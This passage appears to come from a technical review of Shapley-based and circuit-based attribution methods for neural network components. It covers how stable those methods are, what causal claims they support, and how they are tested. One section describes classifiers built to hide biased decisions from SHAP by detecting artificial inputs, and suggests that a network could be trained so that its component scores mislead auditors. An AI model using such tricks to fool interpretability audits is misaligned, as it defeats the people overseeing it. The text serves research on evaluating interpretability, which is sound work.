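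The resulting circuits were still unstable. Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times (the bootstrap) and repeated the whole search each time. Pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 across three models and three tasks, which means that circuits of equal size shared about 72% of their connections. Averaging over prompts removes much of the variation between them, so part of the instability probably comes from the cutoff, where connections with nearly equal scores move in and out of the circuit. The circuits varied more in Llama-3.2-1B than in the smaller GPT-2.

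Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced some of this variation by scoring connections with conductance instead of the common method, which applies integrated gradients to each connection. The two methods can rank the same branches in opposite orders. Suppose the output is the sum of two branches and the input x rises from 0 to 1. The first branch computes y = x² and contributes y², so it adds 1 to the output. The second contributes 0.8x, so it adds 0.8. Conductance gives them scores of 1 and 0.8, but the common method gives them 0.67 and 0.8.

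One study drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a larger collection and compared the circuits found with each. The circuits found with conductance overlapped across the sets at least as much as those found with the common method, and fitted the model's behaviour about as well.

Better scores did not make the circuits stable when the wording changed. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentences followed several templates, and the circuits fell into two groups, with heavy overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Such a clean division is unlikely to be noise. Averaging over both groups would give a circuit that the model may not use for either kind of sentence.

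Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing far less disruptive, with a Jaccard index of 0.80. But they did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, and they derived each circuit from a whole dataset, not a single sentence. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can be worded in countless ways. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which covers short template sentences and small models. Two circuits can also share most of their attention heads but few of the connections between those heads, so head scores may be more stable than these results suggest.

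Adding prompts from the same template cannot show whether scores differ between templates, and confidence intervals computed from those prompts will be too narrow. Scoring each template separately shows whether the scores agree, and should be done before averaging them.

### Small changes and deliberate manipulation

SHAP and similar methods can give quite different explanations for nearly identical inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), whose work Kelodjou and colleagues summarise, found this by looking for the largest change in an explanation that a small change in the input could produce.

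Some of the difference between the scores for similar inputs was sampling noise, since a method that gives different scores each time it is run on one input will also give different scores for two similar inputs. The rest depends on the model. If a small change to the input moves the model's output by at most ε, whichever features come from the input and whichever from a fixed background, then every payoff moves by at most ε and every marginal contribution by at most 2ε. The Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so it also moves by at most 2ε. An exact score can therefore jump only if the model's output also jumps on at least some of the mixed inputs that SHAP constructs. Those inputs may be unlike any real case, so a model that behaves smoothly on real data can still have unstable scores. Taking more samples doesn't remove this instability, and the error bars for a single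 input don't include it, but recalculating the scores for slightly altered inputs does reveal it.

In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a model's developer can deliberately exploit SHAP's use of artificial inputs. They built classifiers that made biased decisions about real people but used a harmless feature whenever an input looked artificial. Because SHAP computes most of its payoffs from artificial inputs, its scores could point to the harmless feature and hide the bias. The scores were accurate for the game SHAP used, so no confidence interval could have exposed the trick. The trick works only if the classifier can tell artificial inputs from real ones, which is harder when missing features are filled in with realistic values.

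Component games may have the same weakness. Removing many components produces activations that never occur on ordinary inputs, and someone could in principle train a network to respond to them in a way that makes the scores misleading. The attacker would need to control training, so this matters mainly when the supplier has a reason to mislead the model's auditors.

### Correlated components

When two components carry nearly the same information, a surrogate model trained on their activations can use either one. Suppose activations a and b each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.99, and the surrogate has to predict a + b. A surrogate that computes a + b is exact, while one that computes 2a has an error of a − b. The variance of that error is 2 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, and the variance of a + b is 3.98, so the second surrogate leaves only about 0.5% of the variance unexplained. But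 on an input where both activations equal 1, SHAP gives a and b scores of 1 and 1 for the first surrogate, and 2 and 0 for the second.

Calculating the SHAP values more precisely doesn't help, because each set of scores is already exact for its own surrogate. Intervals over test inputs don't help either, because the surrogate stays the same. Retraining the surrogate on resampled data, perhaps with a different random seed, would show the scores shifting between a and b. The two scores sum to 2 in both cases, so a researcher can avoid the problem by scoring strongly correlated activations as a group.

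The game on the network itself has no such ambiguity, because the network is fixed and either uses a component or doesn't. But a researcher's evidence may fit several accounts of the network. Méloux and colleagues found that the overlaps between their resampled circuits for GPT-2 small sometimes clustered around more than one value. This would happen if several distinct circuits explained the behaviour equally well, though they note that a few connections near the cutoff could also cause it.

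### Retraining the network

Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in a random order, so two runs of the same recipe give different networks, often with the same accuracy. Even if the two networks behaved identically, their components would not be comparable one by one. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 200 neurons has 200! such arrangements, so neuron 17 in one network need not correspond to neuron 17 in another. Attention heads within a layer can be reordered in the same way.

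One can compare the pattern of scores between separately trained networks. Dixit and colleagues trained each of their small digit classifiers ten times and averaged the results, including the index of how evenly the neurons contribute. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second face classifier, randomly switching off half of its filters during training. Its scores were more concentrated around zero, and it was less affected by the loss of its highest-scoring filters. Removing the top 30 filters still ruined both networks, but the second could lose almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, without much harm. This comparison is not a clean test of retraining, because the training method differed and the second network was slightly less accurate, at 95% against 98%.

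To test directly how much the scores vary between training runs, one could train several copies of a network to similar accuracy, match their components by function and score them all in the same game. Subtracting the sampling variance from the variance between copies leaves the variance due to training. If a matched component's scores have a standard deviation of 0.010 between copies and each score has a standard error of 0.006, the variation due to training has a standard deviation of √(0.010² − 0.006²) = 0.008.

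Using more orderings or test inputs cannot reduce this variation between trained copies. An interval over test inputs describes only one copy, and so does the bootstrap of Méloux and colleagues, who resampled prompts but never retrained a model. The scores of other copies are irrelevant to someone who wants to repair the network they have deployed. But someone who claims that an architecture gives a branch a particular role has a sample of only one if they score a single copy.

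When scores come from a surrogate model, they can vary with the surrogate's training run even if the network stays the same. This may explain the conflicting leading branches in the AASIST3 study. Retraining a surrogate usually takes little computation, so a researcher can easily report the variation.

### Averages, shares and top lists

Researchers rarely publish raw scores, and summarizing them can add instability. Many, including Yuan and colleagues, rank players by the average absolute value of their scores on individual inputs, so that positive and negative scores don't cancel. This is a common way to present SHAP values.

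Averaging absolute scores can make noise look like importance. If a component has no effect but each estimated score has a normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.1, the average absolute score will be about 0.08. Using more inputs does not lower it. With 1,000 inputs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.080 ± 0.004, so the component would appear to matter. Only sampling more orderings per input brings the average towards zero. A simple check is to add a component that cannot affect the output and see what score it gets.

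An average over a group can also be misleading. In Mixtral, the first layer had by far the highest average score of any layer, but most of that came from one expert.

The AASIST3 study used the softmax function to turn scores into percentage shares, which removes the information needed to judge stability. Adding the same number to every score leaves the shares unchanged. For example, if one branch scores 0.4 and five others score 0, the first gets a share of 23%, and it gets the same share if the scores are 10.4 and 10. In the first case only the leading branch has any effect, while in the second it scores 4% higher than the rest. When six shares are nearly equal, an error of 0.1 in one score moves its share by about 1.4 percentage points and shifts all the others too. More precise scores make the shares more precise, but readers still can't see the size of the original scores unless the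 study reports them as well.

The way scores are combined can matter more than noise. Méloux and colleagues used seven versions of the method to search Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the circuit it uses to complete a date with a later year. In six of them, the circuit's prediction differed from the full model's on 19% or 20% of inputs, so they fitted almost equally well. Yet one version that summed the scores gave a circuit of 16 connections, while an otherwise identical version that took their median gave one of 10. The published overlaps imply that the two circuits shared at most three connections. Resampling the prompts with a single version would not show this, so researchers have to repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings and report the range.

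A small difference in score can decide whether a component appears on a list of the top components. *SHAP@k* (2023) uses confidence intervals to find the top features with a stated probability of error, much as Ghorbani and Zou did for filters. Ghorbani and Zou allowed a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of 0.0001. The tolerance is necessary because no number of samples can separate the 100th and 101st filters if their scores are equal. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if at least 100 resampled versions have an average Jaccard index above 0.8. The circuits in their own bootstrap test reached only 0.56.

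## Which causal claims a component score supports

People can read too much into a score even when it is perfectly stable. Take the statement that a certain attention head "handles agreement between subject and verb". It could mean any of three things:

- The head's activations go along with the outcome. For instance, they look different when the subject is plural.
- Changing the head changes the outcome. Without it, the network gets more verbs wrong.
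- The head carries out a particular computation, such as finding the subject and copying its number to the position of the verb.

A claim based on a component score can be associational, interventional or mechanistic. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence about networks in a similar way in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count is rough because it depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

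Joshi and colleagues put counterfactual claims, not mechanistic ones, at the top level of their hierarchy. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as whether the answer to a particular prompt would have been different if a head's activation had been different. Such claims are hard to establish in medicine because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. Joshi and colleagues consider them largely unverifiable for networks too, since one has to specify what stays fixed. But the difficulty seems smaller for networks, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice and decide whether later heads may respond to the change. Even knowing how such changes affect the answer to every prompt would not tell the researcher what the head computes.

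| Scoring route | What the researcher does to the network | Claim the score can support |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on activations | Records activations and changes nothing | Associational |
| Hidden layer treated as the input | Replaces activations in one layer and runs the rest | Interventional, for the units of that layer |
| Gradient methods | Measures the response to very small changes | Interventional, as an estimate |
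| Removing combinations | Replaces components and runs the altered network | Interventional |

None of the routes supports the mechanistic claim. The AASIST3 study used the first route but described branches that the detector "relies on", which is an interventional claim.

### Removal as an experiment

Removing a component is an unusually well-controlled experiment. In a drug trial, the treated and untreated patients are different people, and random assignment makes the groups alike only on average. When a researcher removes an attention head and reruns the network, the input and the other weights stay the same, so no hidden common cause can explain the change in the output.

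The Shapley value averages many such effects, and one can describe it as a randomised experiment. To score component i, draw a number q at random between 0 and 1, keep each of the other components with probability q, and run the network with and without i. If S_q is the set of other components that happened to stay, the average difference is exactly i's Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 E\left[v(S_q\cup\{i\})-v(S_q)\right]dq.$$

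A removal-based score is therefore an ordinary average causal effect. It depends on the payoff, the inputs, the removal rule and how the experiment draws q, the probability of keeping each other component. Suppose any one of three components can do the whole job. Component i then matters only if the other two are missing, which has probability (1 − q)². Its effect is 0 in the intact network (q = 1), 1/4 when q = 1/2, and 1 when it works alone (q = 0). The Shapley value averages over all q and gives 1/3, which is as correct as the other values but measures a different effect.

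Sarpong and Commey describe the interventional Shapley value as showing how the prediction would change if one forced a feature to its baseline value. Strictly, one measures that change by removing only that feature from the intact network. In the Shapley average, this removal has a weight of only 1/n for n components, or 0.4% for the 256 experts of Mixtral.

### Networks that never run

The other 99.6% of the weight falls on networks with other components removed, which nobody uses. Such networks do matter to someone who plans to prune a third of the heads, though mainly the ones missing about a third of their heads. But an average that includes networks with 200 experts removed is of little use to someone asking why the intact network works as it does.

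*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) makes a related criticism of Shapley values for input features. It describes cases in which a feature that matters for a prediction gets a value of 0, or an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value. One cause it proposes is that the average includes combinations of features that make no sense and should not count, whereas employees can come to work in any combination. Held and Yang's rule of ending each ordering early excludes coalitions for a similar reason.

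### Direct and indirect effects

A component can affect the output directly or by changing what later components do. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) separates these effects for input features. In one of its examples, a model predicts bike rentals from the temperature and ignores the season, but the season influences the temperature and so affects the prediction indirectly.

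Suppose the model adds 10 rentals per degree, and compared with the yearly average, winter days are on average 8 degrees colder and today, a winter day, is 2 degrees colder. If SHAP fills in missing features independently, temperature gets −20 and season gets 0. This captures only direct effects, and it gives the same explanation for an equally cold day in autumn. Heskes and colleagues instead let the season change the expected temperature when temperature is missing from the coalition. If the scores are averaged over both orders of adding the features, season gets −40 and temperature gets +20. If season always comes first, season gets −80 and temperature gets +60, because the day is warm for winter. They think the better choice depends on the context.

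In a component game, the score already includes indirect effects. These run through the components that are present, because a missing component is fixed at its replacement value. In a feature game, indirect effects run through the missing features instead, because their expected values shift.

Suppose head A adds 1 to the answer's score directly and also sends a signal that lets head B add 2. The payoffs are 1 for A alone, 0 for B alone and 3 for both, so A's Shapley value is 2 and B's is 1. A's value is the sum of its direct effect of 1 and half of its indirect effect of 2. A researcher can separate the two effects by adding A while holding B's output at the value it had without A, then letting B's output change. This takes one more run for each marginal contribution.

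### Relays

Separating direct from indirect effects does not distinguish a component that computes something from one that only passes it on. If component A computes whether the subject is plural and component B copies the result to the verb's position, they form a chain, and each gets half the credit.

One might try to break the tie using the order in which the components act. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the symmetry property and averages only over selected orders, such as those that put known causes before their effects. The paper tests this on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. When age, sex, native country and race had to come before features such as education and marital status, sex rose from a fairly small share to the largest one, because sex helps predict the later features.

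For components, the order comes from the layers. In the chain from A to B, adding A first gives A no credit, because its signal cannot reach the output without B, and B then gets all the credit. Adding B first gives all the credit to A. Neither result identifies which of the two does the computing. With features, by contrast, a cause added first does get credit, because knowing it already helps to predict the effect.

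Heskes and colleagues also found that declaring an order between two inputs can change their scores even if the causal link between them has zero strength. If a network computes whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, and the answer is yes, each input gets a score of 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first input comes before the second, the scores become 0 and 1/2.

### Do the criticisms of SHAP carry over?

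Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values are a poor general measure of feature importance. Some of their premises change when the scores are for a network's internal components instead of its input features.

Critics of Shapley scores object to both ways of filling in missing features. The conditional way credits features the model ignores and needs a separate distribution for every subset of features, and the interventional way runs the model on impossible inputs. Component scores use the interventional way, so only the second objection applies to them, but it is stronger there because nearly every component depends on earlier ones. The defence of interventional removal by Janzing and colleagues also holds for components. Interventional removal makes the score a true statement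 about the network, though partly about its behaviour on activations that no ordinary input produces.

Kumar and colleagues also show that a redundant feature changes the other scores. If C always equals B, then under conditional filling, counting C as a separate player changes A's share even when the model never uses C. In contrast, a component that the network does not use is a null player and leaves the other scores unchanged, though splitting a component that the network uses still shifts them.

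One objection to additivity is that the sum of two games has no clear meaning. Without additivity, other rules for dividing credit are possible, such as an equal split among all players that are not null. The objection is weaker for components, because the sum of their games often does have a meaning. Accuracy on a test set, for example, is an average over questions, and each question is a game. Shapley values still give every feature the same share when a model multiplies independent features that average zero, even if one feature has the value 10 and another 0.1. Similarly, n components that are all indispensable each get 1/n of the total, whatever they do.

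Kumar and colleagues also argue that Shapley scores do not guide action. Their example is the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 with a variance of 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x has a score of +2, yet any change to x lowers the output. Component scores are a better guide to removal, because they average the effects of removing a component, and Ghorbani and Zou repaired networks by removing components based on their scores. But the scores don't show what strengthening a component would do, so a head with a positive score may do harm at twice its normal strength.

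### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a feature's score reveals about the effect of moving that feature a little from its present value. Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on the baseline (completeness).
- If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function (linearity).
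- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The possible models include ones that combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the conditions on the method, and common neural networks are flexible enough to satisfy the condition on the models. Under these conditions, a test that uses only the scores to distinguish any two behaviours near the present value, such as a rising and a falling output, does no better than a coin flip in the worst case, because its chances of correctly recognising each behaviour add up to at most 1.

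A feature can have the same Shapley score in two models even though a small increase in it moves their outputs in opposite directions. In a simple example, two models each take one feature x, with a current value of 0 and a baseline of 1. The first computes −x everywhere. The second computes x up to x = 0.2, then falls in a straight line to −1 at x = 1. Both output 0 at the current value and −1 at the baseline, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly from 0 lowers the first model's output and raises the second's.

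The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might do better on ordinary trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight datasets. In almost all the tests, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both on whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output and on whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no method did on image pixels.

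Some methods avoid the theorem's limits. The scores are correct for linear models, and the gradient is correct for very small changes. For larger changes, a user can run the model many times. If the output never changes faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%.

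SHAP values compare an input with a background, so a defender could also reply that they were never meant to describe small changes. That is a fair description of the method, but not of how people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect.

The theorem also applies, almost unchanged, when a hidden layer is treated as the input, because activations vary continuously and the later layers are often piecewise linear. A unit's SHAP value therefore cannot be used to determine whether slightly increasing the unit's activation will raise the output.

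The theorem does not apply to a removal game, because it requires continuous variation and each component is either intact or replaced. But the duplicates and the chain have already shown that components with equal scores can have different removal effects, and this can happen at any score. Suppose the payoff is 1 with components A and B both intact, 0 with both replaced, 2φ − r with only A intact, and 1 − r with only B intact. A's Shapley value is then φ, and removing A from the intact network lowers the payoff by r. Since φ and r can be any numbers, the score does not determine even the sign of the removal effect.

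Measuring the effect of removing one component from the intact network takes little extra work, because every sampled ordering starts with such a removal. With 1,000 orderings, each of Mixtral's experts is removed first about four times. Researchers could publish these effects beside the scores.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, when models are trained on strongly correlated features, models that are about equally good must rank interchangeable features in opposite orders. In a test with 20 retrainings, SHAP ranked income first about half the time. As in the earlier example of two correlated activations, this limit affects surrogates but not a removal game on one fixed network.

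### Activity and contribution

Recordings of activity support only associational claims, and they can be a poor guide to what a unit contributes. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) compared activity and contribution directly. They began with an artificial neuron that received 30 sine waves. When the neuron only added them up, each wave's Shapley contribution was the wave itself, and when it doubled the sum, the contributions doubled. When it passed the sum through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the contributions no longer had the shape of the waves.

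The distortion arises because each input's effect depends on the others. An input of 1 gets a Shapley score of tanh(1) = 0.76 if the only other input is 0. If the other input is 3, the neuron is already near its maximum, and the same input gets a score of 0.38.

The next experiment used a network of 36 interconnected units that had learned to continue a chaotic time series. Training set only the weights used to sum the units' activities into the output, while the connections between units stayed random. The payoff was the output signal at every moment, so each unit's contribution could be compared with its activity over time. Unit 32's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, almost flat compared with the others, but its contribution was large. Some units' contributions rose and fell with their activity, some did the opposite, and some showed no relationship, even among units whose activities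 looked similar.

Since the output is a weighted sum, a unit's direct effect is its activity times its output weight. The rest of its contribution comes from how removing it changes the other units' activity. Fakhar and colleagues retrained the output weights after each removal to keep the network stable, so a contribution also reflects how well the output could adapt to losing the unit. They say that retraining did not affect the pattern, citing 50 repetitions with different random seeds. Those repetitions rule out chance but do not test whether retraining had an effect, though a supplementary figure does show the case without it.

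### What a mechanistic claim adds

Knowing how much a unit contributes at every moment does not explain how it makes that contribution. For example, Dixit and colleagues' method can measure how much an expert in Mixtral contributes to arithmetic, but they acknowledge that it cannot identify the parameters or parts of the design that enable this contribution.

A mechanistic claim adds a hypothesis about what a component's activation represents. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that component M carries the sum of the first two. To test this, we run the network on 1, 2 and 3, where the answer is 6, and replace M's activation with its value from a run on 4, 7 and 6. If M carries the sum of the first two numbers, the answer should become 11 + 3 = 14. If M carries only the first number, it should become 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if M carries only the second, 1 + 7 + 3 = 11. Removing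 M would make the answer wrong in all three cases, so we cannot distinguish them by the loss of accuracy.

An interchange intervention is a test that uses the same operation as activation patching, but the researcher predicts the exact new output in advance instead of recording only that the output changed. It is based on the theory of causal abstraction, in which a simple algorithm serves as a summary of the network. Changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same result as changing the matching part of the network. The usual measure is the share of interventions for which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

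Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a perfect score on this measure is weaker than full causal abstraction, which also requires the account to cover all the network's states and requires a causal reason for leaving any part out. Grant and colleagues showed that swaps can also push activations outside their natural range.

Joshi and colleagues discuss steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed direction to the activations and the model becomes, say, more likely to refuse requests. This shows that researchers can use the direction to control refusals, but not that the model itself uses it to represent refusal, since the direction may mix several concepts or trigger a shortcut.

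### More than one mechanism can fit

Méloux and colleagues also asked whether such tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can compute XOR in several ways, such as by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or by checking separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit.

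In one network, 85 circuits gave the right answer on every test input when run alone. On average, each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways that were consistent with their activations. A search for places in the network where interchange interventions would confirm either of two candidate algorithms found perfect matches for both, in 159 different placements altogether.

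As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Preferring the simplest circuit did not single one out, because several were equally simple.

These networks have a very easy task, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations pass the tests. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Language models have to perform far more varied tasks, which might reduce the number further. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

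The Shapley value is unique once the game is fixed, but many mechanisms can produce the same scores. Mechanistic explanations are more specific, but several can still pass the same tests. It may therefore be easier to compare networks than to find the single correct explanation of each. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first identifying that interpretation, and demonstrates the algorithm on toy models and pretrained language models.

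Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. For pruning or repairing a network, any explanation that correctly predicts the effect of the change is enough. Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs requires more, because two explanations that agree on every tested input can still disagree on a new one.

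## Testing a component score

A component score implies something about how the network behaves when its parts change, so researchers can test it by changing those parts and measuring the output. A removal curve tests only whether the scores rank the components correctly, while predicting the effect of a new removal also tests whether the scores are the right size.

### Removal curves

To draw a removal curve, a researcher ranks the components by score, removes them from the top down and plots the payoff after each step. A good ranking makes the payoff fall early. Ghorbani and Zou measured one point on such a curve when they removed the ten highest-scoring filters of Inception-v3 and the network lost about half its accuracy.

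The result counts against a ranking if removing its top components does no more damage than removing others, but random components are an easy comparison to beat. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ranks the attention heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removes the top ones step by step, separately restores them step by step, and records the model's confidence each time. A combined score subtracts the removal result from the restoration result. On one set of prompts, a random ranking scored 7.8, while ranking attention heads by activation size alone scored 92.8. A new method could therefore beat a random ranking by a wide margin and still be no better than ranking by activation size, which takes one ordinary run of the network.

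Which of two rankings looks better can also change as more components are removed. Suppose A and B can each do a job worth 0.7 on their own, and C does a job worth 0.3. The Shapley values are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, while removing each component alone lowers the payoff by 0, 0 and 0.3. Removing the top-ranked component lowers the payoff by 0 under the Shapley ranking and by 0.3 under the single-removal ranking. Removing the top two lowers it by 0.7 and 0.3, so the Shapley ranking now looks better. When some scores are negative, components can be ranked by signed value or by absolute size. Ranking by absolute size can put harmful components near the top, and removing them raises the payoff. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which searches for groups of interacting heads, evaluates rival rankings both ways.

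A more serious problem is circularity, since a removal curve often uses the same removal rule as the scores. For example, the component that always outputs 5 has a high score under the zero rule and a score of 0 under the mean rule, and a test with the same rule gives the matching result in each case. The two curves therefore seem to confirm contradictory rankings. New test inputs don't help, because the agreement comes from the rule. A curve that uses the same rule as the scores can still expose scores that are too noisy or that don't carry over to other inputs.

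The remedy is to compute the scores with one removal rule and test them with others. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each of several domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and removed them under the zero, mean and counterfactual rules. Under every rule, removing a domain's own neurons lowered accuracy in that domain more than removing other domains' neurons did. The size of the drop varied with the rule and was largest under the counterfactual rule, where removing the language neurons lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on language tasks and by 0.4 on the others.

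### Keeping only the top components

Removing a component tests whether the network needs it. Removing the lowest-ranked components first, until only the top ones remain, tests whether those are enough. One of two duplicate components is enough but not needed, because the other can replace it. Each component in a chain is needed but cannot do the task alone. AASIST3's collapse with only one branch left therefore does not refute that branch's score.

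*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a test between these two, replacing the outputs of a chosen set of heads in a single run while all the other components continue to compute and respond. If the original behaviour returns, the replacement works inside the full model. The paper notes that this does not prove the chosen heads would be sufficient alone, since they may rely on the other components.

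### Predicting removals that nobody has tried

A stricter test is to add up the scores of several components to predict the effect of removing them together. If two components have scores of 0.2 and 0.1, removing both should lower the output by 0.3. One can make such predictions for many random sets of components, remove each set, and compare the predicted change with the actual one.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) built a method called COAR around this test in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They removed a fixed number of randomly chosen components at a time by setting their weights to zero. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the network's output from which components are present, and the coefficients are the component scores. The output for each image is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For ResNet-50,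 an image classifier with 22,720 filters, they used 100,000 altered networks, each missing 5% of the filters.

They then removed new random sets that the regression had not used. The correlation between predicted and measured outputs was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for the best rival, which adds up the effects of single removals. Conductance and another method based on integrated gradients did poorly in all three networks tested. A correlation of 0.65 means that the sums account for about 42% of the variation between removals, and interactions may account for much of the rest. In a smaller network, the regression used data from removing 10% of the filters. The correlation was 0.74 at that level, 0.70 with 12.5% removed and 0.68 with 15% removed, but this is only a modest extrapolation.

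None of the four rival methods computed Shapley values, but their likely performance can be inferred from the mathematics. If each other component stays in place with probability q, a component's regression coefficient is its average marginal contribution at that q. Removing 5% of the filters corresponds closely to q = 0.95, whereas the Shapley value averages over all q from 0 to 1. Suppose two components are duplicates, so that having either or both is worth 1. At q = 0.95, each has a coefficient of 0.05, which is close to the usual effect of losing one of them. Each has a Shapley value of 0.5, which predicts far too large a loss. Shapley scores should therefore do worse than COAR at predicting light damage to a network with many backups, and better when the fraction removed varies over the whole range.

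COAR also uses its runs more efficiently. Evaluating one random ordering of 22,720 filters takes 22,720 runs, so 100,000 runs would give each filter fewer than five marginal contributions. In a regression, every run helps estimate every filter's score. KernelSHAP has the same advantage, and differs from COAR mainly in sampling coalitions of all sizes and requiring the scores to add up to the total.

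How strict the test is depends on the measure used. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which scores passages in a prompt, compares only the rank order of predicted and measured effects. Shah and colleagues use the ordinary correlation, which ignores scale. *SPEX* uses R², which penalises predictions of the wrong size, and computes it on 10,000 random removals of input features. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1 but R² is −6. R² is the appropriate measure for Shapley values because they are supposed to divide a payoff, but rank order is enough for a method meant only to rank components.

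When additive prediction fails, the network's response to removal depends on interactions between components, as it did for the attention heads that Butler and colleagues pruned. The scores may still have been calculated correctly, since even the exact Shapley values of two duplicate components fail this test.

### SHAP values against measured effects

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP scores from surrogate classifiers by intervening on the network itself. They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations in layer 7 of GPT-2 small as 32,768 features. On these features they trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and computed SHAP values for both. They then increased 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and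 measured the change in the relative likelihood of "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

The size of a feature's SHAP score had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of its effect for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the small network. Integrated gradients also gave 0.28 for the small network, so SHAP had no advantage. The methods correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80, which shows that agreement between methods is poor evidence that either is right about the network.

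The signs of the scores did not predict the direction of the effects. The correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero, while the correlation for the linear classifier's weights alone was 0.41. Averaging the SHAP values probably explains much of this. For a linear classifier, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean over the test sentences and its mean over the background sentences. Both sets came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to random. Scores for single sentences predicted direction better, but the correlations were still only about 0.1.

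Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of the change. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the features whose activation had changed with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another likely reason is that these features are inactive most of the time, so their background means are small. For a linear classifier, an inactive feature's SHAP value is minus its weight times its background mean, so it is hard to tell from the scores for a shortened sentence what was removed. The experiment covers one small model, one layer and one task.

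### Benchmarks

A benchmark with private tests makes it harder to tune a method to the data used to judge it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and its tasks include arithmetic, science questions and the sentences about Mary and John. Entrants submit scores for the model's components or for the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring fraction, from 0.1% to 50%, and replaces everything else with its activations on a counterfactual input. It therefore tests how well the model works when only the top-scoring parts are kept, under one rule for removing the rest.

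If m is the model's preference for the right answer over the counterfactual one, the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(N)-m(\emptyset)}.$$

The value of f is 0 for a circuit that does no better than the fully replaced network and 1 for one that matches the intact network. MIB summarises f over circuit sizes with CPR, the average of f (higher is better), and CMD, the average distance between f and 1 (lower is better). If f is 2 at half of the sizes and 0 at the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect imitation, but CMD is also 1, compared with 0 for a perfect imitation.

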